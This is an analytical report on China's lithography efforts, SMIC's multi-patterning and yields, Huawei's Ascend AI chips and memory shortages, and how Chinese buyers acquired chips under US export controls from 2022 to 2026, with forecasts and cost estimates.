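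A fab can also introduce an etching tool gradually. Chips go through many etching steps, some of which leave more room for error. The fab can try a new tool on one of these steps, run it beside the old tools and compare the wafers, and it loses little if the new tool fails. Lithography machines are harder to introduce this way because they cost far more, a fab has fewer of them, and each has to place its pattern exactly on top of layers that other machines have printed.

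The controls pushed fabs to adopt Chinese etching tools sooner than Chinese scanners. Advanced fabs lost access to American etching and deposition tools in 2022, while ASML kept selling immersion machines to China and still services them. An ASML machine processes more wafers and yields more working chips than a domestic one, so a fab that could buy from ASML had no reason to try a domestic machine. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs, according to AI Futures Project and The Substrate.

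SMEE, a state-backed company founded in 2002 and meant to become China's ASML, had few chances to learn from customers. In the early 2010s it earned about $50 million from a DUV machine for older chips, then dropped the model for lack of interest. By 2011 it had a prototype of a 90 nm machine, which uses no water under the lens. Tom's Hardware reports that this machine was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project and The Substrate found no significant sales. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine in a post that it soon deleted. Most of the lithography machines SMEE did sell went to packaging plants, which print much coarser patterns.

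Even the rule on domestic equipment gives a fab little reason to choose a Chinese scanner. If lithography takes a quarter of a new fab's tool budget, the fab can buy all its scanners from ASML and still reach 50% domestic equipment by spending two thirds of the remaining budget on Chinese tools (0.50 ÷ 0.75). Chinese toolmakers are already close to that share in etching and deposition.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

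The best-documented trial of a Chinese immersion lithography machine began in 2025 at SMIC, which was testing the machine by September. Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked Shanghai company founded in 2022, supplied the 28 nm machine. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that outsiders could not tell whether SMIC was using the machine in its production process or had only just printed its first patterns.

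On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV lithography machines. Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital and has absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are due to receive the first machines.

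"Mass production" overstates the scale of this. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, so five Chinese machines would equal just under 4% of its output. The 2027 plan would equal about 12%, allowing for the 30% increase in immersion capacity that ASML intends that year. Customers will test the first Chinese machines on their production lines rather than use them to make chips in volume.

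The reports describe a machine that prints 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Aishengna hasn't confirmed them and has published no data on speed or accuracy. For comparison, ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about such news in general, because rumours of Chinese lithography advances, including claims of 5 nm capability, have circulated for years and proved false. These reports are more credible than most, since two people familiar with the programme described small numbers, named customers and admitted delays.

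Most of the machines' components are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers limited output in 2026 (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools*, 2026). Domestic suppliers would therefore have to improve a lot within a year for Aishengna to quadruple its output.

### Why approval takes about two years

Fabs take much longer to approve a scanner than a chemical, which they can approve in five or six months if nothing goes wrong. New DUV machines typically need at least a year of repeated adjustment before they are stable enough for production, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce. During that time, engineers look for the causes of uneven exposure, stray particles, vibration and breakdowns, and the manufacturer alters the machine.

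The fab also has to match the new machine to the old ones. Overlay is the error in placing one layer on top of another, and ASML's best immersion machines keep it to about 2.5 nanometres. If the errors of two machines are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two machines with errors of 2.5 nanometres give a combined error of 3.5. If a machine with an error of 6 nanometres prints the second layer instead, the total rises to 6.5, which may leave a wire touching the wrong contact.

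Masks cause a similar problem. Engineers distort the pattern on a mask to cancel the blurring of a particular lens and light source. A different lens blurs in a different way, so they have to recalculate the distortions and often order new masks.

The fab then approves the machine for one group of layers at a time. It usually begins with the coarse wiring near the top of the chip and leaves the finest transistor layers until last. For each group, the engineers run the same split-batch comparison as for a new chemical. With a year of adjustment first, and then three groups of layers that each need three months in the fab and one month of analysis, the total is:

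12 + 3 × (3 + 1) = 24 months

A fab can shorten this by testing several groups at once, but a failed test adds another round. SMIC's schedule fits the estimate. It was testing the Yuliangsheng machine by September 2025 and reportedly aims to use domestic immersion machines on its production lines from 2027, at least 16 months later. Later machines of the same model need less time because the masks and settings already exist.

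Chinese fabs are also less experienced partners than the ones ASML had. AI Futures Project and The Substrate point out that if yields on an advanced process are already low, engineers find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step ruined a wafer. The controls on foreign inspection tools make this even harder.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine, which fills almost a whole factory floor, generated EUV light but had not printed a working chip.

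The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates it. People involved told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them, earning a bonus when they succeed. Taking a machine apart is a quick way to learn how it works, but old parts can supply only a few machines.

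Chinese EUV light sources are still too weak for production. A group led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, uses a solid-state laser to turn tin into plasma and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. ASML had reached 2.5% by 2013 and later passed 5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's machines. On these two measures, the Chinese groups are where ASML was between 2013 and 2016. But ASML already had complete machines at chipmakers by then, and was measuring the power it could sustain inside a scanner.

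Tsinghua University is working on another kind of source that would take EUV light from electrons in a storage ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference. A powerful enough ring could avoid the problems with tin, but it is still at the research stage.

China's government wants working chips from its prototype EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Mass production would take longer still. ASML needed nine years to get there after delivering its first EUV machine to a customer, so China would start in 2039 if it took equally long from 2030.

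### Two forecasts and their methods

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most explicit forecast of when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and at 5 nm for EUV. They used ASML's history as a base rate.

Each forecast was made in two ways. The first takes the time the global industry needed to go from starting development to commercial use and adds it to the year China started development. The second matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML and its customers took from there.

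| Machine | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | start of development | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | matching machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | start of development | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | matching machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

DUV lithography took 30 years to get from Nikon's first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, or 27 years counting from ASML's first commercial machine in 1991. The corresponding Chinese dates are SMEE's founding in 2002 and its first DUV machine in 2011. EUV took 23 years, from the American research consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's EUV effort could have started in 2015, with the industrial plan Made in China 2025, or in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. By the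 second method, Yuliangsheng's machine is level with ASML's of 2007, and the Shenzhen prototype is level with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

The dates in the table are a starting point, and the forecasters list reasons China could beat or miss them. China can hire ASML's people, steal its secrets, avoid its dead ends and use AI for software and simulation. But Chinese suppliers are weaker than Zeiss and TRUMPF were, and Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist that the country's DUV machines use.

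The base rate for DUV is probably too slow. ASML's 11 years from 2007 to 2018 include the time its customers spent on several generations of chips before anybody wanted 7 nm. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML machines, so a Chinese scanner would enter a fab whose engineers know the process. The early end of the EUV estimate may be too optimistic, because ASML's demonstration machines had printed test chips by 2008 and the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed a wafer. Both estimates also rely on the history of one company, and nobody can say whether ASML was unusually fast or slow.

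The Swiss bank UBS gave a much earlier date for DUV in September 2026, according to TrendForce. It expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, but not to have an EUV machine within ten years. UBS relied partly on a surge in Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers, and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004. Patents indicate what engineers are working on, but a company can file hundreds of them without building a reliable machine.

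UBS puts China where ASML was in 2004, while AI Futures Project and The Substrate put it where ASML was in 2007. UBS still gives an earlier date because it is forecasting when China can build many immersion machines, which ASML managed about two years after 2004. The June forecast from AI Futures Project and The Substrate is for when fabs can use Chinese machines to make 7 nm chips on a large scale. If a Chinese company built many immersion machines in 2029 that could print only 28 nm chips, it would meet the UBS forecast, and the June forecast could still be right.

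The two forecasts agree much more closely on EUV. UBS's ten-year estimate runs to 2036, a year before the earliest date in the June forecast. UBS also compares China's position to ASML's in 2004, 15 years before the first mass production with ASML's EUV machines. On that timeline, China would reach mass production in about 2041.

Other forecasts differ for similar reasons. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019. As of about September 2025, 38 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 80% chance of yes to DerMannOhneEigenschaften's question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023). A company can market a machine long before it works well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative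 set a clearer test for high-volume machines, requiring at least 140 wafers an hour for immersion DUV and 90 for EUV.

The July 2026 reports support UBS's dates for the first machines. If Aishengna builds 20 in 2027, it will be in series production at the start of the UBS range or slightly before it. The reports are much less informative about the June forecast, which already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027. No Chinese fab has yet reported selling chips made with a domestic immersion machine. If approval takes two years, Chinese machines will probably print the easier layers of commercial chips by 2028 or 2029. Large-scale use for the finest layers of 7 nm chips seems more likely in the early 2030s, somewhat ahead of the base rate.

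### When the new machines would affect capacity

The planned output is small compared with the number of foreign machines Chinese fabs already own. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* puts ASML's total deliveries of DUV machines to China at 343 by early 2026, while AI Futures Project and The Substrate count 180 for 2021 to 2024. Neither figure separates immersion machines from simpler dry ones, so they give only a rough range.

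Suppose a Chinese machine meets RAND's threshold of 140 wafers an hour. An NXT:1980Di is rated at about 275, so two Chinese machines do the work of one. Suppose also that machines built in 2026 take two years to approve and later ones take one year. The table compares output staying at 20 machines a year after 2027 with output rising by 20 machines each year, to 80 in 2030.

| End of year | Approved, steady output | Share of foreign fleet's capacity | Approved, growing output | Share of foreign fleet's capacity |
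|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25 | 4–7% | 25 | 4–7% |
| 2029 | 45 | 7–13% | 65 | 9–18% |
| 2030 | 65 | 9–18% | 125 | 18–35% |
| 2031 | 85 | 12–24% | 205 | 30–57% |

China's lithography capacity would therefore hardly change before 2029. It could grow noticeably from about 2030, but only if production keeps rising. In that case, Chinese machines would match the capacity of the whole foreign fleet between 2033 and 2035. This is close to the June forecast for commercial scale, but it depends on an assumed growth rate. ASML, with its established suppliers, plans to expand by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028.

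The comparison with new imports is a little more encouraging for China. Its fabs imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, and replacing those would take about 90 Chinese machines a year, each running at half the speed. In the growing case, Aishengna would build 100 in 2031.

The new machines could help advanced production sooner than these totals suggest. If they took over the easy layers of older chips, fabs could reserve their ASML machines for the difficult layers of AI chips. This would work best in a fab that makes both kinds of chip, because a scanner is hard to move and recalibrate without the manufacturer's help.

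Losing servicing would shrink China's fleet of foreign machines. If 5% of them broke down for good each year, China would lose 9 to 17 a year. The 20 machines planned for 2027 would do the work of 10 foreign ones. If the whole fleet stopped within a year, replacing it at that rate would take 18 to 34 years.

The MATCH Act could also cut the supply of the new machines. The bill as introduced applied to any facility owned by a Chinese toolmaker, and to foreign parts that contain even a small amount of controlled American technology. If the clause survives and covers the critical Japanese parts, Aishengna could lose those parts around mid-2027, when it is supposed to be building four times as many machines as in 2026.

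## Making AI chips in China without EUV machines

Until Chinese lithography machines are ready, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers make their most advanced chips mostly on ASML's immersion DUV machines, using multi-patterning. Huawei's Ascend, China's leading AI processor, depends on this method and on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make.

### How multi-patterning works

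At its resolution limit, an immersion machine prints lines about 40 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is about 80 nanometres. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made by SMIC and found that its finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

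The simplest form of multi-patterning splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between. If the second mask is 2 nanometres too far to the left, half the gaps come out 2 nanometres too narrow and the other half 2 nanometres too wide.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error by using only one exposure for the lines:

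1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition tool covers the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on both sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two spacers now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is half as large.

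Using the spacers as the starting lines for a second round halves the pitch again. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting with lines 128 nanometres apart and ending with fins 32 nanometres apart.

Spacers only produce long, unbroken lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. For wires at a pitch of 32 nanometres, imec counted three cutting exposures with immersion machines, on top of the one that prints the original lines. An EUV machine can make all the cuts in one exposure. imec calculated in 2017 that using EUV for the cuts and for the connections between layers would lower costs by 20%.

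Every cutting mask has to line up with the wires below it. Engineers planning for 7 nm chips allowed an alignment error of about 2 nanometres either way, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, and the electrical behaviour of one connection could depend on as many as 15 masks. ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a whole 7 nm chip with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone, Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2016. ASML sells EUV machines, so it had an interest in the comparison, but TSMC's experience is consistent with it. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018 and switched to EUV for later generations.

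### What the extra steps cost

Suppose a wafer holds 70 large chips and costs $8,000 to process with EUV. Without EUV it costs $10,000, if imec's 20% saving from EUV applies to the whole wafer. Suppose also that 80% of the chips work with EUV, and that each of the 25 additional lithography steps needed without it ruins 1% of the chips. The yield without EUV is then 0.80 × 0.99²⁵, or 62%.

| | Cost per wafer | Yield | Good chips | Cost per good chip |
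|---|---|---|---|---|
| With EUV | $8,000 | 80% | 56 | $143 |
| Without EUV | $10,000 | 62% | 44 | $230 |
| Without EUV, poor yield | $10,000 | 40% | 28 | $357 |
| Without EUV, very poor yield | $10,000 | 20% | 14 | $714 |

The lost chips matter more than the higher cost of each wafer because they also reduce the fab's output, which a government can't fix by paying more per chip.

Large chips suffer most, because a single defect can ruin the whole chip. If defects fall at random, then

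yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × chip area)

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, and calculates that at the same defect rate 12% of chips would work at 800 square millimetres. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, and 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres. Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, joins two dies of the 400-square-millimetre size.

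### SMIC's three generations of 7 nm

SMIC's first 7 nm chip appeared in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, according to TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*. The second generation of the process, N+2, reached Huawei's phones in August 2023, and the third, N+3, followed in late 2025. According to TechInsights measurements reported in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, which makes it slightly denser than TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV, but far less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

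SMIC's transistor density doesn't bring matching performance. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple has better core designs as well as a newer TSMC process, so lithography explains only part of the gap. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, but only if more layers go through two rounds of spacer patterning.

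It is much less certain how many of these wafers SMIC makes. In 2025 SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 Nikkei put the output of all Chinese companies at under 20,000 and their target at 100,000 within one to two years, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*. That month UBS reported a higher target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, in a passage quoted by Improve the News. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

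The SemiAnalysis and Nikkei estimates differ by more than a factor of two for almost the same date. Part of the difference may be that one counts the installed machines' potential output and the other their actual output, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes figures that would settle it. A second producer, Hua Hong, is only starting and should reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

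Estimates of yields and of Ascend output also vary widely. The table gives the yield of the Ascend 910C, the main model of 2025, and total Ascend output for that year. It takes the Reuters figure from Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024), the Financial Times figures from DIGITIMES Asia, the figures from the bank Mizuho from TechNode (2025), and the SemiAnalysis figure from The Decoder.

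| Estimate by | 910C yield | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters' sources, November 2024 | 20% | |
| Financial Times' sources | nearly 40% | 400,000 (plan) |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | about 30% | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | | 800,000 |

The rise in yield from 20% to nearly 40% reportedly made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. But these yields are a poor guide to total output in 2025, because many of that year's 910Cs contained dies that TSMC had made and Huawei stockpiled.

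### How the Ascend compares with Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest processor with the faster memory, performs about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half the rate of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. With 4-bit numbers, which many AI models now use, the 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. The 950DT is closer to the B300 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read its memory, with 4 terabytes a second compared with 8.

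Bandwidth matters because a language model rereads its parameters from memory for each word it generates. Processing the prompt beforehand depends more on arithmetic, so Huawei sells a second version for that stage, the 950PR. It has the same processor dies but cheaper, slower memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same number. The last column below converts Epoch AI's chip mix into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total theoretical computing speed.

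| Processor | Source of the memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably Chinese, not true HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's projected 2026 output comes to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. The 5.9 million processors Epoch AI expects from Nvidia come to 23 million, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power. The 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C because its dies are smaller. If three quarters of Huawei's 2025 chips were 910Cs and the rest were older 910Bs with half the computing power, the number of chips it makes will grow by 88% in 2026, but their total computing power will grow by only about 55%.

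Even 1.5 million may be too high. Epoch AI's total includes 320,000 950DT chips, but in October 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said mass production of the 950DT would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. It has scheduled the first 960 for early 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and the 970 should follow in late 2028. SMIC's move to N+4 would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Unless the design improves, each package would need roughly 3.3 times as much. Larger packages are harder to assemble. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's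 until at least 2030.

### Larger clusters and folded circuits

Huawei makes up for weak processors by connecting more of them. It takes 486 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to match the 4-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia rack of 72 B300s. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the older 910Cs across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system drew roughly four times the power of Nvidia's rack of the time and did 1.7 times the arithmetic, which would mean it used more than twice the electricity per calculation.

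Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 with up to 8,192 processors. In Nvidia's rack, all processors can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of processors, so it connects 64 in each rack, 16 racks in each group and 8 groups in the full system. Messages between distant processors share links and may have to queue.

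Mixture-of-experts models suit this design because they split their parameters into many specialised parts, which can sit on different processors, and use only a few of them for each word. Huawei says that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long, which makes narrow links less of a problem. But Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how fast distant processors can communicate, and there are few results from real workloads. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

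Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two dies and bonds them face to face, so that signals travel a short vertical distance instead of along a long wire across the chip. The first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 phone chip, went into mass production in 2026. It has 53.5% more transistors per unit of area, according to Huawei figures reported in Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. However, it counts the transistors in all the layers together, and Ahmad and Wagner point out that a stacked AMD processor from 2026 would already beat the 2031 target if counted the same way.

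Folding a large AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. If a fab bonds untested dies in pairs and 70% of the dies work, 49% of the pairs will work. If 12% of the dies work, only about 1% of the pairs will. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend before 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made on a 1.6 nm process. China can buy most of the bonding machines because export controls largely don't cover them.

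### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China. The rules cover memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Even an HBM2E stack, a type that dates from about 2020, delivers about twice that limit, at roughly 460 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres. Chinese companies built up large stocks of HBM before the rules took effect, and Epoch AI expects those to run out in 2026.

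CXMT, founded in 2016 and now China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is the country's main hope for producing its own HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. That would be a twentyfold increase in about three years. TSMC, with unrestricted access to tools, increased its CoWoS capacity about ninefold in three years. TrendForce reports that CXMT has started making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's B300, and that Chinese chip designers are testing it.

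Huawei is also designing its own memory. A design it will present in early 2027 bonds a control chip to a stack of five wafers and connects them through 4,096 data lines, twice as many as in the HBM4 standard, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Bonding whole wafers means bad chips go into the stacks along with good ones. If 90% of the chips on each of the five wafers work, only 59% of the stacks will work (0.9⁵). Nobody outside Huawei knows where or how it will make this memory.

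Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3 times to 9, so Huawei's main disadvantage would shift from scarce memory to weak processors. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

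### Whether wafers or memory limit output now

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI identify HBM as the limit on China's AI chip production, but Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the immediate constraint is SMIC's production.

A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would therefore take roughly 43,000 wafers a year, or about 3,600 a month. If the yield were half as good, it would take twice as many wafers.

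Huawei's phones probably use more wafers. The company says it has sold over 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, or about 32 million a year. At 320 good chips per wafer, that requires roughly 8,000 wafers a month.

Together the phones and the Ascend 950s use 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. That leaves SMIC with plenty of spare capacity by SemiAnalysis's figures but very little by Nikkei's. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nikkei is right, a shortage of wafers could be holding back the smaller designers while a shortage of HBM holds back Huawei's better processor.

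The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, TrendForce reports. The 950DT costs more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia (2026). Both contain the same processor dies, so buyers of the 950DT are paying about three times as much mainly for its faster memory. Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, offers about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT.

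### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

The main effect of the controls may have been to give Chinese industry the customers it had lacked. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes an AI market that American sanctions have made captive to SMIC, whose fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee), Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint argues that Beijing can fund the industry without worrying about returns, which makes it partly immune to sanctions. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to Ahmad and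 Wagner, so sanctions on SMIC alone would now achieve less.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. SMIC attributed its record third quarter partly to power-management, memory and controller chips, few of which need a 7 nm process. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports Huawei's estimate that the Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but Huawei gave no sales figures, and Nvidia can't sell its best processors there.

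On the opposing reading, China's output should be compared with what it would have been without controls. Huawei was once the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first for its 5 nm process, but it lost access in late 2020. If N+4 arrives with the Ascend 970 in 2028, Huawei will return to 5 nm density about eight years after losing access, at a higher cost per chip.

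The loss is clearer when measured in computing power. Without controls, Chinese buyers might have taken a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 19% of that, and the roughly 500,000 of them that come from processors with Chinese memory would be 11%. If Chinese buyers had taken only a tenth of Nvidia's output, these percentages would double to 38% and 22%. Other Chinese designers and imported or rented foreign chips narrow the gap further, but the loss is large under any of these assumptions.

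The claims that export controls reduced China's computing power and that they sped up its self-sufficiency are partly compatible, because a country can make a growing share of its own chips and still have far fewer of them. For 2026, the evidence of lost computing power is much stronger. The case for faster self-sufficiency rests on toolmakers' sales and on what happens after 2030. China had already made chip independence a national goal in 2015, so some of the progress would have come without the controls. If the controls sped it up, Chinese suppliers should have gained share faster in restricted types of tools and chips than in similar unrestricted ones, but nobody has made that comparison yet.

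Three other figures would help settle the question. The number of good Ascend dies per SMIC wafer would show whether multi-patterning is becoming affordable or still depends on subsidies. CXMT's HBM output in 2027 and 2028 would show whether China can replace the foreign memory it has been using up. The most important figure is China's annual production of computing power, excluding chips that use foreign dies or memory, as a share of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese factories were starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30% of them for HBM, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

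## Buying, storing and renting chips under export controls, 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies have trained most of their best AI models on foreign chips, although the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Of 22 notable models built in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

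Chinese buyers can get around an export control faster than China can replace the restricted chips because nobody has to build a factory. Buyers need only a seller, a stockpile or a data centre that the rule does not cover. The chips come from TSMC's normal production lines and run software that Chinese engineers already know, so the delay is weeks or months.

### Buying early and buying redesigned chips

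The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept the full computing speed of its A100 and H100 processors, slowed their links, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. It was offering the A800 within weeks of the rule.

Chinese buyers expected Washington to tighten the limits and ordered ahead. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Together, the A800s had the computing speed of about 32,000 H100s. In October 2023 the United States removed the speed of links between chips from its criteria and restricted both the A800 and the H800, which probably stopped most of the 2024 order.

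Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for it. Epoch AI counts these as 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. Chinese buyers paid around $82,000 for computing speed equal to one H100's, far more than an H100 cost elsewhere. The H20 was better value for running trained models, which depends more on memory speed. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

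In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences to export the H200 to China. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed and has more memory. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and the seller has to list remote users from China and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). The rule caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this would allow licences for at most about 890,000 chips, with four times the computing power of all the H20s.

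### Stocks of dies and memory

Huawei lost legal access to TSMC in late 2020 but kept getting dies made there through another company's orders. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million of these dies and stored 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. The stockpiled dies would be enough for 1.45 million processors and the stockpiled memory for 1.6 million. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents per processor, that is at most 1.2 million H100-equivalents, before any losses in packaging.

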